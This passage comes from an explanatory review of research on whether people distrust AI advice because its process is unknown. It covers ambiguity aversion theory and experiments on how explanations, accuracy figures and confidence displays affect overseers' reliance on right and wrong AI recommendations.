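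People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the human process is easier to understand. Bonezzi and colleagues found the same illusion for judges and radiologists. It could easily arise with jokes too, since people often guess what a friend will find funny.

Explaining the recommender in detail helped. According to Dargnies and colleagues' summary of the result, the explanations increased people's understanding, which made them think the algorithm performed better. A gain that comes from higher expected accuracy doesn't count towards the share of distrust explained by ambiguity. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the practical advice to explain algorithms than for the theory that people dislike an unknown process for its own sake.

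In the last of four experiments by Stradi and Verdickt, 600 American investors read the same AI forecast of a 5% return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Only the description of the statistical method varied. Some investors read no description, while others read that the AI used ordinary least squares, a deep neural network, or a method with "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator properties". Investors moved their own expectations further towards the forecast when they read that the AI used ordinary least squares than when they read no description. The other two descriptions made no significant difference.

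So the simple method gained trust, but deep learning did not clearly lose any compared with an AI whose method was unknown. If an unknown process were the main problem, any label should have helped a little. The label about unbiased estimators could describe ordinary least squares, which is the best linear unbiased estimator under standard assumptions. Two labels that could describe the same calculation therefore had different effects, which suggests that investors were responding to how familiar or complicated the words sounded.

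Stradi and Verdickt cite research in which ordinary least squares, the method participants favoured, was the worst of the compared methods at forecasting financial returns, while deep learning did much better. Naming the method therefore increased trust in the least accurate kind of model. The experiment had no human analyst for comparison, so it can't show whether the simpler label would have closed a gap between human and machine.

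### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. The diagrams of medical AI closed between 46% and 98% of the gap with doctors in what people said they would do. The hiring, bread and bike experiments recorded choices that affected people's earnings, and explanations did not significantly increase acceptance in any of them.

In the bread shop experiment, participants' reported trust in AI did not match how often they followed it. Of the groups that received an explanation, the one with the fullest explanation reported the most trust and followed the AI least. The differences in trust between these groups were small, but a larger mismatch appeared when Altintas and colleagues made demand harder to predict. Average trust was lower than when demand was steady (3.82 compared with 4.82), yet participants followed the AI in 48.3% of rounds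 instead of 37.5%, apparently because they trusted their own guesses even less. A researcher using only questionnaires would have concluded that uncertainty makes people reject AI.

Money can't explain everything, though, because Stradi and Verdickt offered prizes for accurate expectations and a label still made a difference. The studies also differ in what people could choose instead of the AI. Patients comparing an algorithm with a doctor can't examine their own moles with any confidence, so an explanation can reassure them without giving them a competing diagnosis. Managers, shopkeepers and bike forecasters were choosing between the algorithm and their own judgment. An explanation also taught them how to do the task, which may have made doing without the algorithm more attractive.

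This could hide a real effect of ambiguity. Suppose that not understanding an AI makes someone treat it as 4 percentage points less accurate than they believe it is. If an explanation removes this penalty but also convinces them that their own accuracy is 6 points higher than they had thought, they will be less inclined to follow the AI, even though they no longer mind its process. An experimenter could detect this by asking participants to estimate both accuracies before and after the explanation. A simpler design would offer some participants a choice between the AI and their own judgement, and others a choice between the AI and an expert, with and without the same explanation. If this reasoning is right, the explanation should increase use of the AI more when the alternative is an expert.

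The workers in the hiring experiment come close to the second situation, because they chose between the algorithm and another person. Acceptance did rise slightly among the workers and fall slightly among the managers, but neither change was significant. Also, the managers the workers could choose were ordinary participants, not experts.

People may also react differently to the name of a simple method than to the method itself. The hiring equation was an ordinary least squares regression, but the managers who saw it weren't told that name. The name alone, without an equation, had won over the investors. A familiar name can make people feel informed while still letting them imagine that the method is clever. That is harder to imagine when the equation is visible and has only three inputs, which may have disappointed managers who expected something more sophisticated. The two experiments differed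 in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but researchers could easily test the idea by showing some managers the name, others the equation, and a third group both.

If that is what happened, the investors' result fits the part of the ambiguity account about feeling ignorant, because the label increased their reliance even though they learned almost nothing from it. The bread shop result is harder to explain this way, because participants answered questions about the explanation and apparently felt they understood the AI very well, yet used it less. Feeling informed can't be enough to make people accept an AI when it also makes them feel they can do better.

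Finally, an explanation can reveal something that people dislike. The hiring equation showed that the algorithm deducted 0.35 points from every man's score. Workers in the basic group already knew that the algorithm used gender, but not which sex it favoured, and on average they expected it to hire slightly more men than women. In pairs of workers with similar scores, 85% of those it hired were women. If workers cared only about their own chances, seeing the equation should have made women more willing to choose the algorithm and men less willing. Dargnies and colleagues found no such difference between the sexes. Perhaps workers of both sexes disliked seeing gender in the formula, and this offset some benefit of understanding it.

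The experiment could have tested this by showing one more group of workers the equation of the gender-blind algorithm. If an unknown process deters people and the deduction for men hid the benefit of disclosure, more than 59.1% of this group should choose the algorithm. The same explanation works less well for the managers. They earned money only for picking the better worker, so they had a financial reason to welcome a deduction that improved the predictions, but they were no more willing to use the algorithm after seeing it.

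## Whether avoiding an unknown process is reasonable

An overseer's reliance is well calibrated when they follow an AI system's right advice and reject its wrong advice. They usually can't tell right advice from wrong at the time, so they need a policy for systems whose accuracy is unclear. The overseer in the alpha-maxmin example overrode such a system because they gave extra weight to the worst case. If that caution is an error, they would be better calibrated if they followed the system, but if it is reasonable, they are already well calibrated and should change their mind only if they get better evidence about the system.

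### The argument that it is a mistake

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a circumstance in which two options lead to the same result should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg's choices violate this principle. The violation is easiest to see with a single urn, as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler show in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the ball drawn is yellow, the first two bets both lose and the other two both win, so yellow should not affect either choice. A person who prefers red to blue should therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

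Many people are unmoved by this argument. Chen cites a 1974 study in which 80% of participants still avoided ambiguity after hearing about the paradox. So Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, look for consequences of avoiding ambiguity that such people would find embarrassing. One is that they may pay to avoid information.

Suppose a bet on this urn pays €10 if the ball is yellow, and the bettor can add either red or blue as a second winning colour. The bettor judges each bet by its worst case. "Blue or yellow" wins with 60 of the 90 balls, so the bettor values it at €6.67. "Red or yellow" might win with only the 30 red balls, so the bettor values it at €3.33 and plans to add blue. Now suppose someone will reveal whether the ball is yellow before the bettor chooses. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one third, while the urn may contain no blue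 balls, so the bettor will switch to red. If they foresee this, they know the information will leave them with the bet they value at €3.33, and they should be willing to pay up to €3.33 not to hear it.

Theorists can avoid this result, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the alternatives are no better. In some models, for example, people stick to their plans by disregarding the possible urn contents that would make them switch, so their beliefs depend on their plans as well as on the facts. An overseer with the bettor's preferences might turn down a free test of an AI system, which is hard to defend when the overseer's job is to catch its mistakes.

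The case against avoidance is simpler when an overseer knows how often a system is right on the relevant cases. Suppose it is right on 88% of scans of a certain kind and a doctor is right on 80%. A doctor who always ignores the system will make 80 more mistakes in every 1,000 scans than one who always follows it. Theories that permit ambiguity aversion don't justify this, because the odds are known. Accepting a lower chance of a correct diagnosis is reasonable only if the doctor also values something else, such as being able to explain the diagnosis to the patient.

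### The defence from lack of evidence

Gilboa and colleagues argue that people sometimes have no basis for assigning a probability. They imagine a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", a title that means nothing to the people who read it. Savage's theory requires those people to assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites, but any number they chose, including 50%, would be arbitrary. Gilboa and colleagues think it is more rational to admit ignorance than to make up a number and act on it.

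Their more serious example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause other deaths, and nobody knows the probability of either. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and an arbitrary probability would be a poor justification to give their parents.

On this view, rational choices should be consistent with each other and rest on evidence. Consistency alone is not enough, since someone can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be certain that smoking is harmless. When evidence is missing, people can stick to an accepted default or choose the option with the best worst case. Gilboa and colleagues concede that neither policy is perfectly rational. Defaults can entrench the status quo, and worst-case reasoning violates the sure-thing principle.

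They also doubt that the principle has much force in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. Applying it requires bettors to consider combinations such as black from one urn and red from the other, but bettors draw from only one urn and never learn which combination occurred. Similarly, a patient who chooses a human surgeon over a robot will never learn how the robot would have done.

This defence could justify a hospital in keeping its doctors in charge when nobody has tested an AI system on patients like its own, since using doctors is the accepted default and their worst case may be better. But if the hospital has just as little evidence about its doctors, worst-case reasoning gives no reason to prefer them. The defence also fails once the hospital has tested the system on thousands of its own patients, because it can then estimate probabilities from the results. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues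 (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two senses in which a choice can be rational. In the stronger sense, the person can convince others that the choice is right. In the weaker sense, nobody can convince the person that it is wrong. Avoiding the untested system may be rational, but only in the weaker sense. Avoiding a thoroughly tested and more accurate system is rational in neither sense, at least for someone who cares only about accuracy.

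### When somebody else knows the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit that is useful in ordinary life but misapplied in the laboratory. People who offer a bet or a bargain often know more about it than the person they offer it to, as a used-car dealer does, so it makes sense to be wary. People remain wary in the laboratory, where nobody is trying to cheat them. As support, Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Halevy's experiment with two-stage odds, where 96% of the participants who could combine the stages were indifferent to ambiguity and 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. This result suggests that ambiguity aversion is more a mistake than a considered preference, but it doesn't show that the mistake is a misplaced fear of better-informed people.

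Chen tested the idea with bets that the experimenter knew no more about than the participants did. In the first experiment, 418 people in Zurich each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to the others in their session. They also said how much they valued four bets that each paid €4. Two were on a fair coin, and two were on which symbol most of the other participants would send. In 14 of the 16 sessions, participants preferred the bets on symbols to the bets on the coin.

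Those participants had no financial reason to state their values carefully, so Chen ran five more sessions in which people chose one bet and received the winnings. Each person's ambiguous urn now held one ball for every other participant, marked with the symbol that participant had sent. People again tended to prefer the ambiguous bets.

However, participants may have thought they could guess the symbols. In one session, 60% of them sent the same arrow, so anyone who guessed the popular arrow had better than even odds. People were also more likely to bet on the urn if they believed that one symbol was much more common in it. Chen accepts that this confidence may have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity. The experiments are therefore evidence that the aversion is weak when no other party is better informed. They are weaker evidence that people enjoy ambiguity.

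Other experiments have had mixed results. Chen describes one by Oechssler and Roomets in which the contents of the urn depended on where balls landed after bouncing down a box past nails. Volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing their purpose. Most participants still avoided this urn, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the experimenters had told participants that the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off. When Li, Turmunkh and Wakker had fellow participants fill the urn in 2020, they found no aversion. Wariness of better-informed people can explain this result, but not why participants avoided the urn filled using the box of nails. Perhaps people feel more able to guess what their peers will do.

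### Secret methods and methods that nobody understands

Whatever causes the laboratory result, wariness of a better-informed seller can be good reasoning. Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an AI system but keeps both its method and its test results secret. The hospital believes that half of such systems are right about 95% of its patients and half about 75%, an average of 85%. Its own doctors are right 82% of the time. It also believes that vendors publish their results nine times out of ten if the system is good and one time in ten if it is poor. A vendor who publishes nothing is therefore nine times as likely to have a poor system as a good one, and the expected accuracy is

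0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%.

The hospital should keep relying on its doctors, because the vendor's secrecy is evidence that the system is poor. This reason would apply even if the hospital didn't dislike ambiguity.

Suppose instead that the system is a neural network whose makers can't explain how it works either. They aren't hiding the method, so the missing explanation isn't a sign of poor quality. If the hospital has no other reason for doubt, the expected accuracy is still 85%, and refusing the system means three fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred. By Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument, wariness is a mistake here. But the makers may still know things that the hospital doesn't, such as which patients' data the network was trained on or how it performed in unpublished tests. If they keep this information secret, the hospital has a reason for caution even though nobody understands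 the method.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a paper by Zeckhauser suggesting that investors tend to be not cautious enough when the other side knows much more than they do, and too cautious when neither side knows the odds. An overseer would make the same mistakes by accepting a vendor's secret formula while rejecting a well-tested network that nobody can explain.

The same reasoning applies to human advisers. A surgeon who earns more by operating also knows better than the patient whether the operation is necessary. People have reason to be wary of anyone who knows more than they do and has different interests, whether that party advises them in person or sells them a machine.

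### When test accuracy does not carry over

An unknown process can justify caution even when nobody is hiding anything, because a system may do well in tests for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. In an invented example, a hospital tests a system on 1,000 chest scans, half of them from patients with a lung disease. Staff use a portable scanner for the sickest patients, and it prints a mark on each image. The mark appears on 450 of the 500 scans with the disease and on 50 of the 500 without it. The system has been trained in a way that means it relies only on the mark. It is right about 450 of the scans with the disease and 450 of those without it, so its accuracy is 90%.

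A clinic that has no portable scanner then starts using the system. Since none of its scans have the mark, the system classifies every patient as healthy. If half of them have the disease, it is right 50% of the time. The clinic's doctor is right 80% of the time, and would make 30 more mistakes per hundred patients by following the system. The 90% figure was correct for the original hospital, and a larger test there would have confirmed it. But anyone who knew the system looked for the mark could have seen that the figure didn't apply to the clinic.

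The doctor may not know whether the system has such a flaw. If *q* is the probability that it does, following the system will be right, on average,

(90 − 40*q*)% of the time,

which is less than the doctor's own 80% when *q* is above 0.25. A doctor who thinks a flaw is more likely than that should ignore the system, and this caution is an ordinary judgement about accuracy. At exactly 0.25, following and ignoring the system are equally good. If the doctor could find out how the system works, they would follow a sound one and ignore a flawed one, and they would be right

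0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 80% = 87.5% of the time.

Knowing the process is therefore worth 7.5 correct diagnoses per hundred patients.

A large enough test on the clinic's own scans would be just as useful, but it would take time and require confirmed diagnoses, and the clinic would have to repeat it whenever its equipment or patients changed. Knowing the process would help the doctor anticipate which changes matter.

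This benefit depends on the explanation being true. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a system that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend. The system relies on ethnicity, but ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, so a separate program that explains its predictions attributes them to age. People who believe the explanation will often predict the system's output correctly, but they will make mistakes in cases that don't follow this correlation. Similarly, if someone told the clinic's doctor that the system examined lung tissue, the doctor would have less reason to suspect a flaw than with no explanation.

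### Is it a double standard to demand more of AI?

Doctors can also rely on misleading cues, and they can't always say which cues they use. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Bonezzi and colleagues found an illusion of understanding that is consistent with this explanation.

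Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. One could accept the first premise and reject the second, because a single AI system may advise thousands of clinics, so one hidden flaw in it can do more harm than one doctor's bad habit.

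Peters rejects the first premise. Supporters of the premise cite experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If people can invent reasons so easily, a judge's or a doctor's explanation may reveal little about how they reached a decision.

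Peters replies that giving a reason affects what people do next. When participants in a follow-up experiment chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In another experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many then defended a view they hadn't expressed. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience comes under similar pressure to apply the same standard to the next applicant. So even a reason the recruiter made up afterwards can help others predict later decisions. A program that explains a neural network doesn't change how the network decides. If the network uses ethnicity, it will go on doing so however often the program's explanations mention age instead.

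This difference is real, but it may not make human decisions much easier to predict. Because others rarely accuse people of inconsistency, Peters infers that people generally live up to their stated reasons. But an applicant usually sees only one of a recruiter's decisions, so they couldn't detect an inconsistency. A recruiter can also apply a bad reason consistently. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

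The argument also applies only to systems that need a separate program to explain them. Dargnies and colleagues showed participants a hiring equation that was itself the algorithm, so it determined every later decision. Any reason a manager stated would constrain the manager's later decisions less strictly.

### Predicting humans and AI in the same task

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested whether people can predict a human's success better than an AI's when neither gives any explanation. They recruited 119 students in Zurich to play a video game about landing a spaceship between two flags. The students played 30 practice rounds, landing successfully only about 10% of the time. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human, chosen so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often. Each recording stopped between half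 and three quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but didn't learn whether they had been right.

| Landings | Correct predictions for the AI | Correct predictions for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, students knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed, students knew who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
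| Successful, students did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed, students did not know | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, the students predicted the human about nine percentage points better than the AI. The gap was similar whether or not they knew if a human or the AI was flying, so prejudice about machines can't explain it. The likely cause is how the AI flew. Humans usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down, while the AI tended to fly outside the flags and slide back along the ground.

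Overall, the students predicted the outcome of the AI's landings correctly about 58% or 59% of the time. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had predicted success for every landing, because 60% of the landings succeeded, so knowing the AI's success rate would have been at least as useful as watching it fly. Watching the human fly made predictions roughly six to eight percentage points more accurate than that simple rule. An overseer who has to step in before a failure would have trouble knowing when to do so with this AI, since even students who knew it was flying recognised only slightly more than half of its failures.

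This result gives some support to those who demand more transparency from AI than from people, but it comes from one unfamiliar game and an AI with an unusual style. Kandul and colleagues note that people predict machines well in some simpler tasks, such as classifying images. The AI came without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have made it as easy to predict as a person.

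The students didn't notice the gap. When asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. Those who had landed more often during practice were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. People's impressions of how predictable a decision-maker is can therefore be unreliable, and an overseer who relies on them may distrust a predictable system or trust an unpredictable one.

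## Whether explanations help overseers reject wrong advice

An explanation that makes people follow an AI system more often has reduced their distrust. But overseers are also supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and an explanation helps them do that only if it makes them treat right advice differently from wrong advice.

### Following more advice and telling right from wrong

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. An overseer follows 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows what might happen if the overseer received each of two kinds of explanation.

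| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| An explanation that helps the overseer spot mistakes | 64 | 4 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises both rates by 20 percentage points. The overseer follows 20 more recommendations, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong, so they make 12 more correct decisions without getting better at spotting mistakes. A manager could get the same result by telling overseers to accept more advice. If the system were right only half the time, following more of its advice in this way would not add any correct decisions, and with a worse system it would reduce them.

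Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations would also make 80 correct decisions. The overseer who is good at spotting mistakes does no better, because they reject 16 right recommendations along with 16 wrong ones. Overseers improve on a system only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, which is hard when right ones are four times as common.

Relieving ambiguity aversion would, by itself, only make all advice more persuasive. Suppose an overseer is 70% confident in their own judgement and follows a recommendation only if it seems more likely than that to be right, after they subtract ten points because they don't understand the system. They will reject a recommendation that seems 75% likely to be right, because it counts as only 65%. If an explanation removes the ten-point penalty, they will follow that recommendation and every other one that seemed between 70% and 80%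 likely to be right. Some of these are wrong, and the overseer still can't tell which. To reduce the number of wrong recommendations they follow, an explanation has to contain something that differs between right and wrong advice, such as a step the overseer can see is mistaken.

So even if distrust of AI decisions came entirely from aversion to an unknown decision process, removing that aversion would not make overseers better at catching errors. It would still improve decisions where they had been rejecting too much good advice.

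### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student diagnosed 15 real cases, for a total of 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT, and then divided the points again. Students earned more money for themselves and for a donation to patients when they put more points on the correct diagnosis. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

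About half of the students saw only the advice. The others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. Accuracy here means the final probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

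Khanna and colleagues give three slightly different versions of these effects. Their abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, while their main text estimates a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4. They report a net gain of 3.2 points, which follows from the main text's figures:

0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2.

The abstract's figures imply a smaller net gain:

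0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9.

The explanations therefore helped by two or three points overall, and only because the AI was usually right. If the two effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, explanations would do more harm than good if its accuracy fell below about 42% (using the main text's figures) or 52% (using the abstract's).

The harm was greatest among students who had been right before they saw wrong advice. They had given the correct diagnosis an average probability of 80%. This fell to 36% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21% with one. Students who had been wrong and then saw right advice gained about as much from the explanation, ending at 88% with it and 75% without it.

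To find out how much the students trusted the AI, Khanna and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should hold after new evidence. Let *p* be the probability a student gave to the AI's suggested diagnosis beforehand, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall equally on the other four diagnoses, the new probability should be

*p*μ ÷ (*p*μ + (1 − *p*)(1 − μ) ÷ 4).

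If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student who is 10% confident in the answer it recommends should become 55% confident after seeing the advice. Khanna and colleagues inferred from students' behavior that, when the advice was right, they treated the AI as 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. Those figures would move the same student to 70% and 77%. When the advice was wrong, students treated the AI as 75.8% accurate without an explanation and 79.2% with one. Explanations raised trust by about the same amount in both cases, so they did little or nothing to help students tell right advice from wrong.

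These students already gave unexplained advice more weight than its accuracy justified, so explanations didn't need to overcome an aversion. This doesn't refute the ambiguity account, because the calculation can't separate how accurate they believed the AI to be from how they felt about relying on it. But it shows that explaining a system to people who aren't reluctant to use it can increase their overreliance.

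When the advice was wrong, explanations hurt the most capable students most. Among the quarter whose own diagnoses were most accurate, explanations added 4.2 points when the advice was right and subtracted 10.0 when it was wrong. These effects almost cancel out when 73% of the advice is right. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence passes a threshold, or only to less skilled users. They calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them, but they did not test it. If people learned that a missing explanation meant low confidence, they would take it as a warning, and the policy might work better than calculated.

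### An explanation that nobody reads

Under the ambiguity account, even an empty explanation should raise reliance if it makes people feel informed. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could look up an explanation of it, even if they never looked it up. This false sense of understanding could then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

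Ostinelli and colleagues think that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, and that people mistake this feeling for understanding. The effect also depended on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. People may also rely more on an algorithm because a company willing to explain it seems to have nothing to hide. In that case, they would be making an ordinary inference about quality.

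This is some of the better evidence that feeling ignorant of the process makes people reluctant to rely on AI, because nobody learned anything about the process. It is also a problem for oversight. An unread explanation can't help an overseer judge whether a particular recommendation is right, so any reliance it adds will apply to good and bad advice alike. A company could put a link marked "How this works" beside every decision and gain trust from people who never click on it.

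### Explanations written by language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how these explanations affect people's reliance on the answers. In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and never learned which ones. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

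| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The difference is negative for unsupported answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs.

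When Theta explained its answers, participants rated how well it justified them almost identically whether the answers were right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). The researchers had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong one was, and it wrote a fluent case for each. If a system can argue equally well for either answer, its argument alone gives overseers little basis for rejecting wrong advice.

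Explanations did less harm in an experiment that Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They showed 240 German-speaking adults 16 used-car listings and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. A language model gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

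For 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations, this means following about 3.5 more right ones and 0.6 more wrong ones. Decisions improved, and the trade-off was much better than for the medical students. This still doesn't show that explanations helped people recognise mistakes, because the effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly. With or without explanations, participants overrode the AI too often. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed. They received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to try harder.

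Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants more of the process. Alongside the overall advice, these participants saw the AI's separate verdicts from each car's photographs and technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). People were treating agreement as confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

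Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis with a similar result, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations don't always increase reliance, since staff at Tapestry overruled the model they could understand more often than the one they couldn't. There too, understanding a model changed how often people followed its advice but didn't make them better at judging when to follow it.

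### Answers that are cheap to check

Explanations help most when they let overseers check the answer for themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the experiment with Theta contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see that the answer was wrong. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. With only three such questions, something else about them may have contributed to the difference.

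Links helped for a similar reason. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but ignored them and 19.5% when there were no links. Careful people may have been more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference.

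Whether an overseer should check an answer depends on what the check costs. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs €40. A check that catches every mistake is then worth €8 per answer on average. If the check takes 20 minutes and the overseer's time costs €30 an hour, it costs €10 and isn't worth doing. If an explanation points to the exact page that settles the question, the check might take four minutes and cost €2, which makes it worth doing every time.

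However, the same explanation might convince the overseer that only one answer in 25 is wrong. The overseer would then value a check at €1.60 and skip it. Something like this may have happened with Theta. When participants had links, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Participants also opened links slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. A designer who wants overseers to catch errors may therefore do better to provide sources without a persuasive explanation.

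Mishra and colleagues give a similar reason for their result. Their explanations described how the AI had judged each car but gave no further evidence about the car. They cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations are useful when they let people confirm or reject an answer. They also cite an experiment in which seeing how a model worked made people less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

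Knowing the process can still help an overseer reject wrong advice if it shows where the system will fail. At the clinic whose system relied on a portable scanner's mark, explaining that reliance would help because the explanation is true and the doctor can tell which patients it applies to. An overseer can rarely learn as much from a list of the words or features that influenced an answer.

### Overall accuracy and confidence in each case

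Disclosing a system's accuracy helps overseers decide how much to rely on it in general. If you are right 65% of the time, an 80% success rate is a good reason to follow the system. But the figure is the same for every recommendation, so overseers can't use it to decide which ones to reject. The same limit applies to both statements in Nguyen's trial of precise and vague accuracy figures.

A system that reports its confidence in each answer could do more. Suppose it marks 70 of its 100 answers as confident and is right about 95% of those, and marks the other 30 as doubtful and is right about 45% of those. Overall it is right 80% of the time. An overseer who is right about 65% of every kind of case could follow the confident answers and decide the doubtful ones alone, and would then be right

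0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 65% = 86% of the time.

This is better than the overseer or the system could do alone, and the overseer doesn't need to know how the system works. But the system's stated confidence has to be accurate, and the overseer has to be better than the system on the doubtful cases. If the overseer also gets only 45% of those cases right, the two together are no more accurate than the system alone.

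People don't always use a model's confidence to decide when to follow it. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people to estimate the rents of seven apartments, see a model's estimate and then revise their own. Some also saw a graph of the probability the model assigned to each possible rent. Those who saw the graph moved closer to the model's estimate than those who didn't, whether the graph showed a narrow range or a wide one. They did so even when the graph had two peaks and the model's estimate lay between them, at a rent the model had given a low probability.

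The ambiguity account can explain this result, because a graph makes the model less ambiguous by turning unknown odds into known ones. Alternatively, the graph may have made the model look more sophisticated. Either way, people became more willing to follow the model but paid little attention to how uncertain it was. The experiment can't show whether the graphs would have helped them reject bad estimates, because McGrath and colleagues scored the answers as if the model's own estimates were the true rents.

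Khanna and colleagues found that showing students probabilities made them more cautious about an AI's diagnosis, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, while others saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single diagnosis. They were correct slightly less often when the AI was right (85.7% compared with 89.0%), so overall accuracy was about 68% in both groups. When an explanation accompanied the probabilities, students' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong fell from 18.2% to 11.6%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing story makes an uncertain recommendation seem certain.

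*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people can rely less on language models that express uncertainty. That can be a mistake if people also become more doubtful about right answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people used a language model with a standing warning not to rely on it, with its uncertain words highlighted, or with advice that only implied the answer. All three measures reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers in at least some versions of the task. But they generally did not improve reliance overall, and some participants became more confident after making a bad decision about whether to rely on the AI.

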